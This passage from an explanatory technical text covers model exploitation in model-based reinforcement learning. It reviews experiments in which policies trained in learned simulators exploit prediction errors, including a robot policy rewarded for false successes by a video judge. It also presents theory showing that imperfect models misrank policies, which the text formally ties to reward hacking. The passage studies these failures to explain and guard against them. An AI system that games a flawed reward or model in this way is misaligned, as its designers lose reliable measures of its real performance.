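| Randomness while the policy trained | Score in the real car-racing game |
|---|---|
| None added | 388 ± 157 |
| Small Gaussian noise (variance 0.01) | 442 ± 171 |
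| Large Gaussian noise (variance 1) | 180 ± 132 |
| None, in a model trained with dropout | −36 ± 20 |
| Dropout at every step, in a model trained with dropout | 610 ± 267 |
| Random policy, for comparison | −53 ± 41 |

A little Gaussian noise raised the score slightly, but a lot cut it by more than half. This fits the rise and fall in the temperature table, though Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce that table.

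The two dropout rows are the best evidence that randomness can prevent exploitation. Training the model with dropout made it less accurate on test data, and a policy that practiced in it with dropout turned off was nearly as bad as random driving. Turning dropout on during practice raised the policy's score to 610 even though it made the predictions less accurate still, so greater accuracy can't explain the gain. Averaging the predictions from many selections of units at each step didn't help. It gave the policy one fixed simulator again, and the score was −53, so the policy seems to have needed the variation itself.

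But the varied task still has to resemble the original. When Wellmer and Kwok trained a model without dropout and then applied dropout during practice, the Take Cover score fell to 339. They concluded that the random changes had altered the task.

### Errors that noise leaves in place

Noise works against exploits that depend on precise conditions, but it doesn't correct a prediction that is consistently wrong. If the model never sent a fireball toward the right-hand wall, because the recordings contained too few examples of an agent standing there, the agent wouldn't need precise movements to exploit the error. It could walk to the wall, stay there, and survive at any reasonable temperature.

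Random errors in the reward are even less useful as a remedy. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) analyze REINFORCE, a basic learning method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. They show that reward noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the average direction of learning. It only makes each estimate less precise, and using more rollouts reduces this effect. An exploit with an inflated average reward would therefore keep its advantage. Temperature and dropout can do more because they change the predicted states, so a small disturbance early in a rollout can prevent the later states the exploit depends on.

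Missing data is still a problem for newer systems. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), improves its policy purely inside a learned model of Minecraft and also draws its predicted states at random. *Physical AI* discusses Dreamer 4 alongside *World Models* and notes that imagined rollouts remain limited by the model's accuracy and the coverage of its data. For games more complicated than Take Cover, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed using the trained agent to collect new recordings and then retraining the model.

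Choosing the amount of noise is also a problem. The model scores in the temperature table are highest at 0.10, where the agent learned nothing useful, and they don't show that 1.15 is the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber found that setting by running the agents in the real game, which took 500 runs for the five temperatures. Doing that many runs is easy in a video game but not on a physical robot, and offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow any.

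## Imagined gains in continuous control and robotics

A robot controller has to choose a force for every joint at every step, which gives an optimizer many more ways to find a favorable model error than the three possible actions in Take Cover. Dharna and colleagues write that surprising AI behavior mostly circulates as informal anecdotes. In continuous control, a few researchers have measured such behavior by comparing predicted and real returns, while other papers show only a single example.

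### Predicted and real returns on simulated robots

Kurutach and colleagues tested six simulated bodies: a swimmer, a snake, a hopper, a half-cheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane), a four-legged ant and a humanoid. For the first five, the reward is mostly forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions. The humanoid's reward depends on the height of its head.

Kurutach and colleagues used runs of 200 steps for the swimmer and the snake and 100 for the others, although benchmark runs with such bodies often last 1,000. Short runs leave less time for prediction errors to accumulate. For the swimmer, they collected only 15 real runs per round, while a single policy update used 250 imagined ones. They deliberately varied the real runs by using a different amount of randomness in each run's actions and by randomly changing the policy's parameters. The exploitation that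 followed therefore can't be explained by recordings of one fixed behavior.

The swimmer result described earlier, in which predicted return rose while real return fell, came from training a policy in a single learned network. The pattern recurred round after round, even though each round added real data from the latest policy. New data may correct the errors that the last policy exploited, but the next policy can exploit others. Kurutach and colleagues plotted both measured returns during training, but this case covers only one task, and they don't quantify the gap.

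Kurutach and colleagues have less direct evidence for the half-cheetah and the ant. Training on several networks instead of one improved real performance more noticeably on these two bodies than on simpler ones. They explain that these two need more complicated dynamics models, which give the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. That is plausible, but they did not plot predicted against real returns for either body.

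The difference may have another cause. The state given to the network left out information about contact with the ground, so it was incomplete for all four of the legged bodies. A single network might therefore predict a running half-cheetah poorly in ways that would hurt any policy trained in it, whether or not the optimizer exploited the errors.

### Following the model's gradients

An optimizer that differentiates through the model's predictions uses a method called *backpropagation through time*. To find how the first action $a_0$ affects the state $T$ steps later, with the later actions held fixed, it multiplies the model's derivatives along the whole rollout:

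$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial a_0} = \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial s}(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}) \cdots \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial s}(s_1, a_1)\,\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial a}(s_0, a_0).$$

Since training doesn't target these derivatives, they can be badly wrong even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose the model's prediction differs from the truth by $0.01 \sin(1000a)$, where $a$ is the action. The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, so the model would do very well on a validation test. But the slope is off by as much as 10, and an optimizer that follows it may move the action in the wrong direction.

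The multiplication can also make gradients explode or vanish over a long rollout. In one dimension, 100 factors of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000, and 100 factors of 0.9 to about 0.00003. Kurutach and colleagues capped large gradients, but that doesn't restore vanished ones, and the policy could still get stuck at a poor solution. They also tried training the model on its errors over several steps instead of one, but this did not significantly improve the policies.

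*Likelihood-ratio* methods avoid the model's derivatives altogether. They estimate the gradient of the model return as

$$\nabla_\theta \hat\eta = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $R$ is the total predicted reward of a rollout and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The only derivatives are those of the policy, which the program knows exactly. The price is that the method needs many rollouts, because it learns only from which actions happened to precede high rewards.

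Using a single learned model, Kurutach and colleagues compared backpropagation with two likelihood-ratio methods, a plain policy gradient and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO also limits how far the policy can change in one update. Both methods were more stable than backpropagation and reached much better final performance, with TRPO the best. The plain policy gradient has no such limit, so the limit can't explain the whole improvement. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of backpropagation's trouble came from exploiting wrong slopes and how much from exploding or vanishing gradients.

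Avoiding the model's derivatives also did not end exploitation. The swimmer policy whose real return fell was itself trained with TRPO.

*Dream-MPC* compares gradients computed through the true simulator with gradients computed through a learned model on a simple pendulum task. The simulator gradients stayed at a reasonable size as the number of planned steps grew, but the variance of the learned model's gradients increased significantly. The effect was worst for Grad-MPC, an earlier planner that starts from random action sequences, and its signal-to-noise ratio deteriorated badly beyond ten steps. The paper's own planner, which starts from a trained policy's actions, was much more stable.

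These results come from three training runs on one task. Noisy gradients make learning erratic but, unlike exploitation, don't necessarily push the policy toward overestimated states. The paper also cites Georgiev and colleagues (2025), whose work suggests that learned models can give cleaner gradients than the true dynamics on some problems.

### Planning as an adversarial attack

Image classifiers can be fooled by *adversarial examples*. An attacker follows the network's gradients to make small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, until the network mislabels it. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, argue that an agent planning with a learned model is effectively attacking that model in the same way. The agent adjusts a sequence of actions until the model predicts a high reward.

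By this analogy, a better optimizer can produce a worse plan because it is also better at finding inputs for which the network's predictions are wrong. Boney and colleagues suggest that this may be why few planners had used gradients, even though gradients work so well for training networks. Planners are in one respect more vulnerable than classifiers, because an attack on an image usually has to keep the changes small, while nothing in an ordinary planning objective keeps the actions close to the recorded ones.

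Boney and colleagues' first example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, two on the feeds and one on an output stream. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below 300 kilopascals. They trained a recurrent network on recordings of conventional controllers tracking random targets, then used gradients to optimize a sequence of valve settings. The optimized plan moved the valves abruptly. When they applied it to the reactor, the outcome was far from the prediction and the pressure exceeded the limit. They show predicted and actual curves only for this plan, so the example does not establish how often such failures happen.

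In the half-cheetah experiment, Boney and colleagues trained three models for 300 episodes each with PETS, an existing method that combines several networks and plans by random sampling. They then kept the models fixed and changed only the planner. One planner used the *cross-entropy method*, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones, and samples again near those. The other used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer. They ran each planner with and without a penalty for unfamiliar plans and averaged the real returns over five episodes per model.

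| Planner | Real return without the penalty | Real return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | Failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Without the penalty, Adam's actions drove the physics simulator into unstable states, so there is no return to report. Planning with the same models worked well when the search was weaker or when the penalty constrained it. The cross-entropy planner had collected the models' training data, so Adam's plans may also have been less similar to that data. The penalty's benefit to the cross-entropy planner is less certain, because the difference of about 2,000 is less than twice its standard error even if we treat all 15 episodes as independent.

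The penalty comes from a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that learns to remove random noise from recorded data. Given a short stretch $x$ of states and actions, it returns a cleaned-up version $g(x)$. If $x$ resembles the recordings, little needs correcting, whereas an unfamiliar stretch usually changes more. The planner therefore maximizes

$$G_{\text{reg}} = G - \alpha \sum_\tau \lVert g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \rVert^2,$$

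where $G$ is the predicted return and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The autoencoder is also a neural network, so the planner might exploit its errors too. Boney and colleagues argue that it won't, because a denoising autoencoder learns the direction in which data become more probable, rather than a probability whose slope might be wrong. In theory, the correction $g(x) - x$ is proportional to that direction, so a planner can use it without differentiating the autoencoder. But in their experiments they used the simpler penalty above and differentiated through the autoencoder, because avoiding this brought no benefit. Their argument doesn't fully cover that version, although the half-cheetah returns suggest that it worked.

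They also found that the penalty made no noticeable difference on the cart and pole, where the model was already very good after a few episodes and both planners stayed within the data. The cart needs one force per step, while the half-cheetah needs six. The number of action dimensions may not be the whole explanation, though, because the two tasks also differ in how hard their dynamics are to learn.

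### Robot policies trained in generated video

Recent robot policies often map camera images and a written instruction to arm movements. A learned simulator for training such a policy has to generate video, which a second network then classifies as showing a completed task or not. The policy can be rewarded for a false success in two ways. The video may show a completed task when the same movements would fail on the real robot, as in the rollouts that *WoVR* describes, or the second network may classify an accurate video of a failure as a success.

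*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) documents an error in the generated video itself. A robot had to fit a square piece over a stick with a clearance of 5 millimeters, and in one real attempt the square got stuck. The generated video of the same movements was accurate until the final frame but missed the jam. An error this small would hardly matter to someone judging the video's realism, but the jam determined whether the attempt succeeded.

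This is one wrong prediction, and Zhu and colleagues do not show a policy that learned to seek out such errors. They describe these errors as relatively rare on their validation data. That is only limited reassurance, because optimization can make a rare error common if it earns reward.

Their training method shows how that could happen. The policy produces eight videos from the same starting images, and the judge gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program then calculates a weight for each video by subtracting the group's average reward from the video's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If seven attempts fail and one is a false success, the false success gets a weight of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The update makes the actions in the false success more likely. If all eight had received a 0, the program would have discarded the group. A false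 success therefore influences the update most at starting positions where the policy otherwise always fails.

The judge also has many chances to make a mistake, because it scores successive eight-frame clips and counts the whole attempt as a success if any clip passes a threshold. If it wrongly passed one clip in a thousand, and these mistakes were independent, it would count 18 percent of failed 200-clip attempts as successes. Overlapping clips share errors, so the real figure would be lower. Zhu and colleagues report that their judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false successes, was above 0.95 on every simulated task. But even a judge that reads a video correctly can give the wrong result if the video itself is wrong.

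Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the judge's two kinds of mistake separately in *World-Env*. At the threshold they chose, the judge recognized 93 percent of the successes, but 13 percent of the attempts it called successful had failed. With a stricter threshold, that share fell to 10 percent, but the judge missed more than a third of the successes. All of their published figures are consistent with a test set of just 40 attempts, 14 of them successful. If the set was that size, the 13 percent comes from two failed attempts that the judge called successful.

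Xiao and colleagues also show how a video model can fail when it is trained only on successes. They trained one version on successful human demonstrations and another on those plus the policy's own attempts, which included failures. The first version could not correctly show what happened to objects after a wrong action, because it had seen almost no wrong actions. Policies trained in it succeeded on 66 percent of tasks on average, compared with 80 percent for policies trained in the second. This shows that a poor simulator produces worse policies, but not that the policies exploited its errors, because Xiao and colleagues do not report whether success in the video rose while real success stalled.

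Some visual errors do little harm. Adding random noise to the generated images reduced success on one group of tasks only from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, and random color changes had even less effect. Such errors don't favor any particular action, whereas a simulated square that doesn't jam when it should makes a bad movement look good.

Despite these errors, both methods improved the policies they started from. In the physics simulator that served as the real environment, Zhu and colleagues raised average success from 34 to 58 percent using 1,280 recorded attempts. The trained policy also learned to lift a misaligned square and try again, while the original policy kept pushing until time ran out. On the physical robot, success rose from 16 of 30 trials (53 percent) to 21 of 30 (70 percent), a difference that could be chance. Neither paper compares the trained policy's success rate in generated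 video with its real success rate, so the size of any imagined gain is unknown.

### A small gap on Acrobot Swingup

*Dream-MPC* found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, the two-link pendulum task, and suggested a short prediction horizon and constant replanning as the reasons. The version it tested predicts 15 steps ahead and has no penalty for uncertain predictions, so such a penalty can't explain the small gap. The planner averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so the predicted returns could have been much higher than the actual ones.

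Replanning can also make exploitation worse, as Boney and colleagues found on the half-cheetah. Their planner began each search from the previous solution, so the same actions went through more rounds of optimization before the robot carried them out. Observing the real state after each step corrects the model's accumulated errors, but reusing the old plan gives the optimizer more time to exploit the remaining ones.

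The amount of search probably matters too. *Dream-MPC* considers five action sequences and improves each with a single gradient step, which takes 75 model predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for Grad-MPC. In separate tests with another learned model, *Dream-MPC* reports that planning further ahead or taking more gradient steps lowered the real score in some environments, and suggests that model errors may be the reason. Acrobot also has only one motor, so in that respect it is more like the cart and pole than the half-cheetah.

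## When an imperfect model ranks policies wrongly

A large error in predicted returns is harmless if it is the same for every policy, but a much smaller error can do harm if it puts two policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines model exploitation in terms of this ordering and proves that almost every imperfect model ranks some policies in the wrong order.

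### A definition based on order

Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the real return of policy $\pi$ and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its model return. The model and the environment are *exploitable* if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\eta(\pi) > \eta(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\eta(\pi') > \hat\eta(\pi).$$

The two share rewards, starting states and a discount factor, and may differ only in their *transition model*, the rule that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. The definition also depends on which policies are considered, so a model can be safe for choosing among one set of policies and unsafe for another.

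An optimizer that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ gains model return and loses real return, which is the failure described in earlier sections. But the definition is met whenever such a pair exists, even if no optimizer finds it.

### What small prediction errors guarantee

Researchers usually judge a model by the size of its errors, and the classic result about error size is the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that if every transition probability and expected reward in a model is close enough to its true value, then every policy's return in the model is close to its real return. In their version, the permitted error is inversely proportional to the square of the product of the number of states, the number of steps and the largest possible return.

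Later versions measure the error in the transition probabilities by *total variation distance*. For two distributions over next states, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If a push topples the pole 10 percent of the time in reality and 11 percent of the time in the model, and there are no other outcomes, the distance is 0.01. Let $d$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give as their starting point, the lemma then reads

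$$|\eta(\pi) - \hat\eta(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$, the bound is 99. No return can exceed 100, so the lemma says almost nothing here. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the standard proof, which adds a new error of $d$ at every step, even for the part of the probability that has already gone wrong. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction $1-d$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-d)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. This gives

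$$|\eta(\pi) - \hat\eta(\pi)| \le B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)},$$

and they construct an example that reaches this bound exactly. In the case above it is about 50, which is still half the scale.

The bound holds for all policies at once, including the one the optimizer selects, so it remains valid after selection. At worst, the model undervalues the truly best policy by $B$ and overvalues the selected policy by $B$, so the selected policy's real return falls short of the best by at most $2B$. But the model can still misrank two policies whose real returns differ by less than $2B$.

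### Why almost every imperfect model reverses some pair

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that, on any set of policies that contains an open subset, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless at least one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A transition model is *trivial* if all policies earn the same return in it, and two transition models are *equivalent* if they rank every pair of policies the same way. An *open subset* includes, along with each of its policies, all policies that differ from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities.

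The proof can be pictured geometrically. At any policy, the real return and the model return each have a gradient, the direction of policy change that raises that return fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Small steps in that direction and in the opposite direction give two policies, one with the higher real return and the other with the higher model return.

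Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, and the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the real return and $(1, 0.1)$ for the model return. These gradients are less than six degrees apart, but a small step in the direction $(-0.05, 1)$ lowers the real return at a rate of $0.05$ and raises the model return at the same rate. The model therefore wrongly ranks the new policy above the old one.

The model can avoid ranking policies wrongly only if the two gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset, though their lengths may differ. The two transition models must then be equivalent. The proof uses the fact that a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to all policies.

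The reversals can also occur among policies good enough to use. The theorem applies to the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, however small, and to the set of policies that choose one action with a probability of at least, say, 99.9 percent in every state, because both sets contain open subsets. The theorem also covers two reward functions in one environment, which formally links it to reward hacking.

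The theorem may not apply to a policy with few parameters, because such a policy can't adjust its action probabilities independently in every state. The paper's example has three states and one policy parameter, the probability of choosing the first action. One of the wrong models in the example mixes the true transition probabilities with 30 percent uniform randomness, yet it ranks all the policies in this family correctly.

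### Finite sets of policies

Ten saved policies do not form an open subset, and the results are weaker for someone choosing among them. If the ten real returns all differ, a model will rank the policies correctly as long as its error on each return is less than half the smallest gap between any two. An open subset has no such margin, because it contains policies whose returns are arbitrarily close together.

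*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether, for every finite set of policies, some model ranks them differently from the environment without reversing any pair. Such a model could differ only in its ties, for example by giving two policies the same return when one is better in the environment. For reward functions, the answer is yes under mild conditions. For transition models, the paper gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns 1 in the first state only. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy ranks highest and the second lowest, so all transition models rank the three policies the same way.

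The paper's conclusion that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" seems too strong, because in its counterexample no model can be exploited, however wrong it is. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee that a harmless but different model exists, and the paper leaves open what conditions would restore that guarantee.

### Will an optimizer find the reversed pairs?

In the example with two gradients, an optimizer that follows the model's gradient moves in the direction $(1, 0.1)$, and the real return rises almost as fast as it could. To raise the model return while lowering the real return, the optimizer would have to move nearly at right angles to the model's gradient. A small step along the model's gradient lowers the real return only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. This is more likely late in training. Close to the best real policy, the real gradient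 is almost zero, so the model's errors can determine the direction of the remaining steps.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large a reversal is. For two exploitable models in the three-state illustration, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, on a scale where the highest possible return is 10. The model with the smaller reversal had the larger worst-case error, 0.81 compared with 0.64. These models came from a computer search through random transition probabilities, so they don't show what is typical of trained networks.

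In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) measured how often a learned model puts two policies in the wrong order. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a cheetah and a walker, using three learning algorithms in a physics simulator. They then compared each policy's return over 500 steps in a learned model with its return in the simulator. The rank correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. If there were no ties, the model reversed about 19 of the 990 pairs for the cheetah and 99 for the walker.

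The model ranked policies this well partly because errors it makes on both policies cancel out when they are compared. For policies from the same training run, Ariq and Ahmad found that the difference between the model's two errors was 67 percent of the largest difference possible given the size of each error for the cheetah, and 11 percent for the walker.

But none of the 45 policies had trained against the model. When Ariq and Ahmad gave ten policies per body another 500 gradient steps in the fixed model, the share of reversed rankings rose to 30 percent for the cheetah and 20 percent for the walker. The average real return fell by 22 points for the cheetah, where the original policies had scored between 40 and 116, and by 29 points for the walker, where they had scored between 24 and 171. The rankings became less reliable, as we would expect when policies move away from the data, but surprisingly,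 the return predicted by the model did not rise on average. This is a small preprint with two tasks, so the exact rates may not generalize.

Rankings can be much worse when the model lacks important information. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports a task in which the agent could not observe how obstacles would move or how strongly friction-like damping would slow its motion. The action that looked best in the model differed from the best action in reality 94 percent of the time. Training the model to rank actions by their true outcomes left this figure unchanged and raised the prediction error from 0.037 to 0.315. An earlier attempt used the model's own predictions as the standard, and the model learned to predict the same rollout for every action. The 94 percent figure doesn't measure how serious the mistakes were, since several actions may have been nearly as good as the best.

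### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a graded version of exploitability. A model and an environment are exploitable at tolerance $e$ if some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders by the two, and the policies' returns differ by more than $e$ in both.

A reversal this large requires the model's errors on the two policies to add up to more than $2e$. By Lobel and Parr's bound, each error is at most $B$, so no such reversal is possible if $B \le e$. Setting $B = e$ and solving for the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the *safe horizon*

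$$H = \frac{(1+e) + \sqrt{(1-e)^2 + 4e/d}}{2}.$$

If the effective horizon is no longer than $H$, the model can't reverse any pair by more than $e$, whatever the set of policies. Under the same condition, every model return is within $e$ of the real one, so the policy that scores best in the model is at most $2e$ worse than the truly best policy.

With a tolerance of one full step's reward, $e = 1$, and a worst-case error of $d = 0.01$, the safe horizon is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. With $d = 0.0001$, it is 101 steps. Reducing the worst-case error a hundredfold therefore lengthens the safe horizon only about tenfold.

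This square-root relationship assumes that the tolerance stays fixed as the horizon grows. One step's reward is 9 percent of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1 percent at a horizon of 101. If we instead set the tolerance at 10 percent of the largest possible return, the same bound gives a horizon of $1 + 0.1/(0.9d)$, which grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

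| Worst-case error $d$ | Safe horizon, tolerance of one step's reward | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

A horizon longer than $H$ removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make the model rank policies wrongly. Large reversals need errors in the worst possible places. In the paper's example of a tight case, one action is safe, the other risks ending all reward, and the model has the two swapped. In the three-state illustration, the bound allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual ones were 0.66 and 4.35, respectively.

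The discount factor determines the horizon here. This horizon is different from the number of steps the model predicts before restarting from a real state, a quantity that Janner and colleagues use in their return bounds.

### Scarce data and shorter planning

Shortening the horizon has a drawback that the formula doesn't account for. If someone trains with an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe horizon guarantees a reliable ranking of policies by 11-step returns, but that ranking may be wrong if they care about the next 100 steps. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues studied this tradeoff in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) by planning with one discount factor and evaluating the result with another.

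Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. For each environment, they created datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. They estimated the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies and the rewards from the observed averages. The smallest datasets had 50 transitions to cover 20 combinations of state and action. They then computed the best policy in each estimated model for discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated each policy in the true environment with a discount factor of 0.99.

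The loss was typically lowest at an intermediate discount factor. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, but averaged below 0.65 even with 50 runs. That is an effective horizon of less than three steps, for a task with an effective horizon of 100. Such short horizons probably worked best because, in these random environments, each action leads to any of five states and its effects soon fade. In a task where an early choice matters much later, planning three steps ahead would probably cause a larger loss.

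Jiang and colleagues explain the result as overfitting. With a discount of 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). As the discount rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, up to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in an environment of this size. A longer horizon therefore gives errors in the estimated model more policies to choose from, much as a larger pool of options increases the optimizer's curse. Their bound on the loss, for known rewards between 0 and 1, has two terms:

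$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}.$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount used for evaluation, $\gamma$ the one used for planning, $n$ the number of samples for each state and action, $S$ and $A$ the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal. The bound holds with probability at least $1-p$. The first term is the loss from shortsighted planning, which shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the loss from model error, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data.

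They also found that cross-validation could choose a discount close to the best fixed one at each dataset size, without access to the true environment. Cross-validation is more reliable here than in the robot experiments, because random actions in a ten-state environment soon reach most of the situations any policy could encounter.

### Applying the theory to real systems

The inevitability theorem and the safe horizon both assume finitely many states and actions. A robot's joint angles are continuous, and total variation distance works badly for them. If the real dynamics are deterministic and the model predicts a single next state that is slightly wrong, the two distributions don't overlap, so $d = 1$. The formula then gives a safe horizon of $1 + e$, or two steps for $e = 1$, however small the error.

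Even in a finite environment, $d$ is the worst error over all states and actions, and computing it requires the true probabilities that the model is supposed to estimate. Kearns and Singh avoided this problem by relying on the model only in states where the agent had tried every action many times.

Measuring the ranking itself is easier. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends running a set of policies in both the model and the real environment and counting the pairs that are ranked in the same order. It also notes that recent papers on generative world models almost never report exploitation. The set of policies needs to include some optimized in the model, since Ariq and Ahmad's model ranked the original 45 well but became less reliable after only 500 more training steps.

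## Planning with a model that reports its uncertainty

Temperature and dropout make all of a learned simulator's predictions more random, including the accurate ones. A model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction can keep its predictions sharp where it has plenty of data and spread them out where it has little. A planner that accounts for this spread usually has less to gain from a lucky error in an unfamiliar state.

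### Caution on a simulated cart and pole

Schneider tested this idea on a simulated cart and pole. The pole starts upright, and the controller has to move the cart to a new position as fast as possible without dropping the pole. Dropping it incurs a penalty of one million. He had in mind factories that want a production line to respond faster without losing much output while it learns.

He first built a simple linear controller from 20 recorded steps. It could bring the cart back from 10 units away, but the pole fell when the cart started farther out. He then used the controller to record 50 transitions, starting one unit from the goal, and fitted a nonlinear model to them with *Bayesian locally weighted regression*. This method gives nearby data points more weight and predicts a probability distribution for the next state that is wider where data are scarce.

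Schneider compared two planners that used these same 50 transitions. Both divide the range of states into a grid and compute the lowest total cost $V(x)$ of finishing the task from each grid point $x$. One planner treats the model's best guess as certain. The cautious planner averages over the predicted distribution when that distribution is wide, by repeatedly applying the update

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min_u \left( L(x,u) + \mathbb{E}[V(x')] \right),$$

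where $L(x,u)$ is the immediate cost of action $u$ and $x'$ is the uncertain next state. If even a small part of the distribution lies among states where the pole falls, the penalty makes the action very expensive.

The planner that used only the model's best guess moved the cart safely from 12 units away but crashed from farther out. The planner that accounted for uncertainty succeeded from 17. On its first attempt, it kept the pole within about 7 degrees of vertical and overshot the goal instead of braking sharply. Schneider added the data from each attempt and planned again, and the penalty fell from 12,393 to 7,114 and then 6,270 without the pole falling. Since both planners started from the same data, the difference comes from how they used the uncertainty. But this is a single learning run on one simulated task.

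In the same year, Atkeson and Santamaría compared learning with and without a model on a pendulum swing-up task. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen cite the comparison in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) for both the data efficiency of model-based methods and the problem of model bias. Atkeson found that early in learning, planners often did better when allowed to deviate somewhat from the learned model to reduce the cost function.

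### Averaging over plausible models

A small dataset is compatible with many models. If $p(\phi \mid D)$ is the probability of the model parameters $\phi$ given the data $D$, a planner can maximize the average of the model return over all of them,

$$J(\theta) = \int \hat\eta(\theta;\phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi,$$

instead of the return under the single best fit.

Suppose a robot has only driven slowly, and two models fit its recordings. In model A, which has a probability of 60 percent, the brakes work as well at high speed. In model B, the wheels slip and the robot hits a wall.

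| Action | Return in model A | Return in model B | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast and brake late | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Drive slowly | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A planner that uses only model A drives fast and expects a value of 100. Averaging over both models reduces the value of driving fast to 20, so the planner drives slowly. It would drive fast only if model A had a probability above 80 percent.

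The planner has to average the returns rather than the predicted positions. Suppose the robot stops 10 centimeters before the wall's position in model A, which has a 60 percent probability, and 4 centimeters past it in model B, which has a 40 percent probability. The average position is 4.4 centimeters before the wall, so a planner using that average would predict a safe stop despite the 40 percent chance of a crash.

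Averaging a policy's return over the plausible models, weighted by their probabilities, has the same effect as the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend to correct the optimizer's curse. If the probabilities are right, the chosen policy's estimated return is correct on average, even though the policy was chosen for its high estimate, because the estimate already allows for error. This condition is hard to meet because the set of plausible models has to include one close to the truth.

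### PILCO step by step

Deisenroth and Rasmussen applied this kind of averaging in PILCO, the method that learned to swing up a real pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. Its dynamics model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The main assumption is that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a function called a kernel measures the similarity:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right).$$

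Here $x$ combines the state and the action. The length-scale $\ell_i$ determines how quickly similarity fades along dimension $i$, and $\sigma_f^2$ is the overall variance of the function. PILCO sets these values by making the recorded data as probable as possible. For a new input $x_*$, the process then gives a mean and a variance,

$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

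The vector $y$ contains the recorded changes in one state variable. $K$ contains the similarities between recorded inputs, and $k_*$ contains the similarities between the new input and the recorded ones. The noise variance is $\sigma_w^2$, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

With a single recording, a length-scale of 1, an overall variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the predicted variance is about 0.01 at the recorded input, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The predicted mean approaches zero as the distance grows, so the model predicts no change in the state far from its data, but with a large variance.

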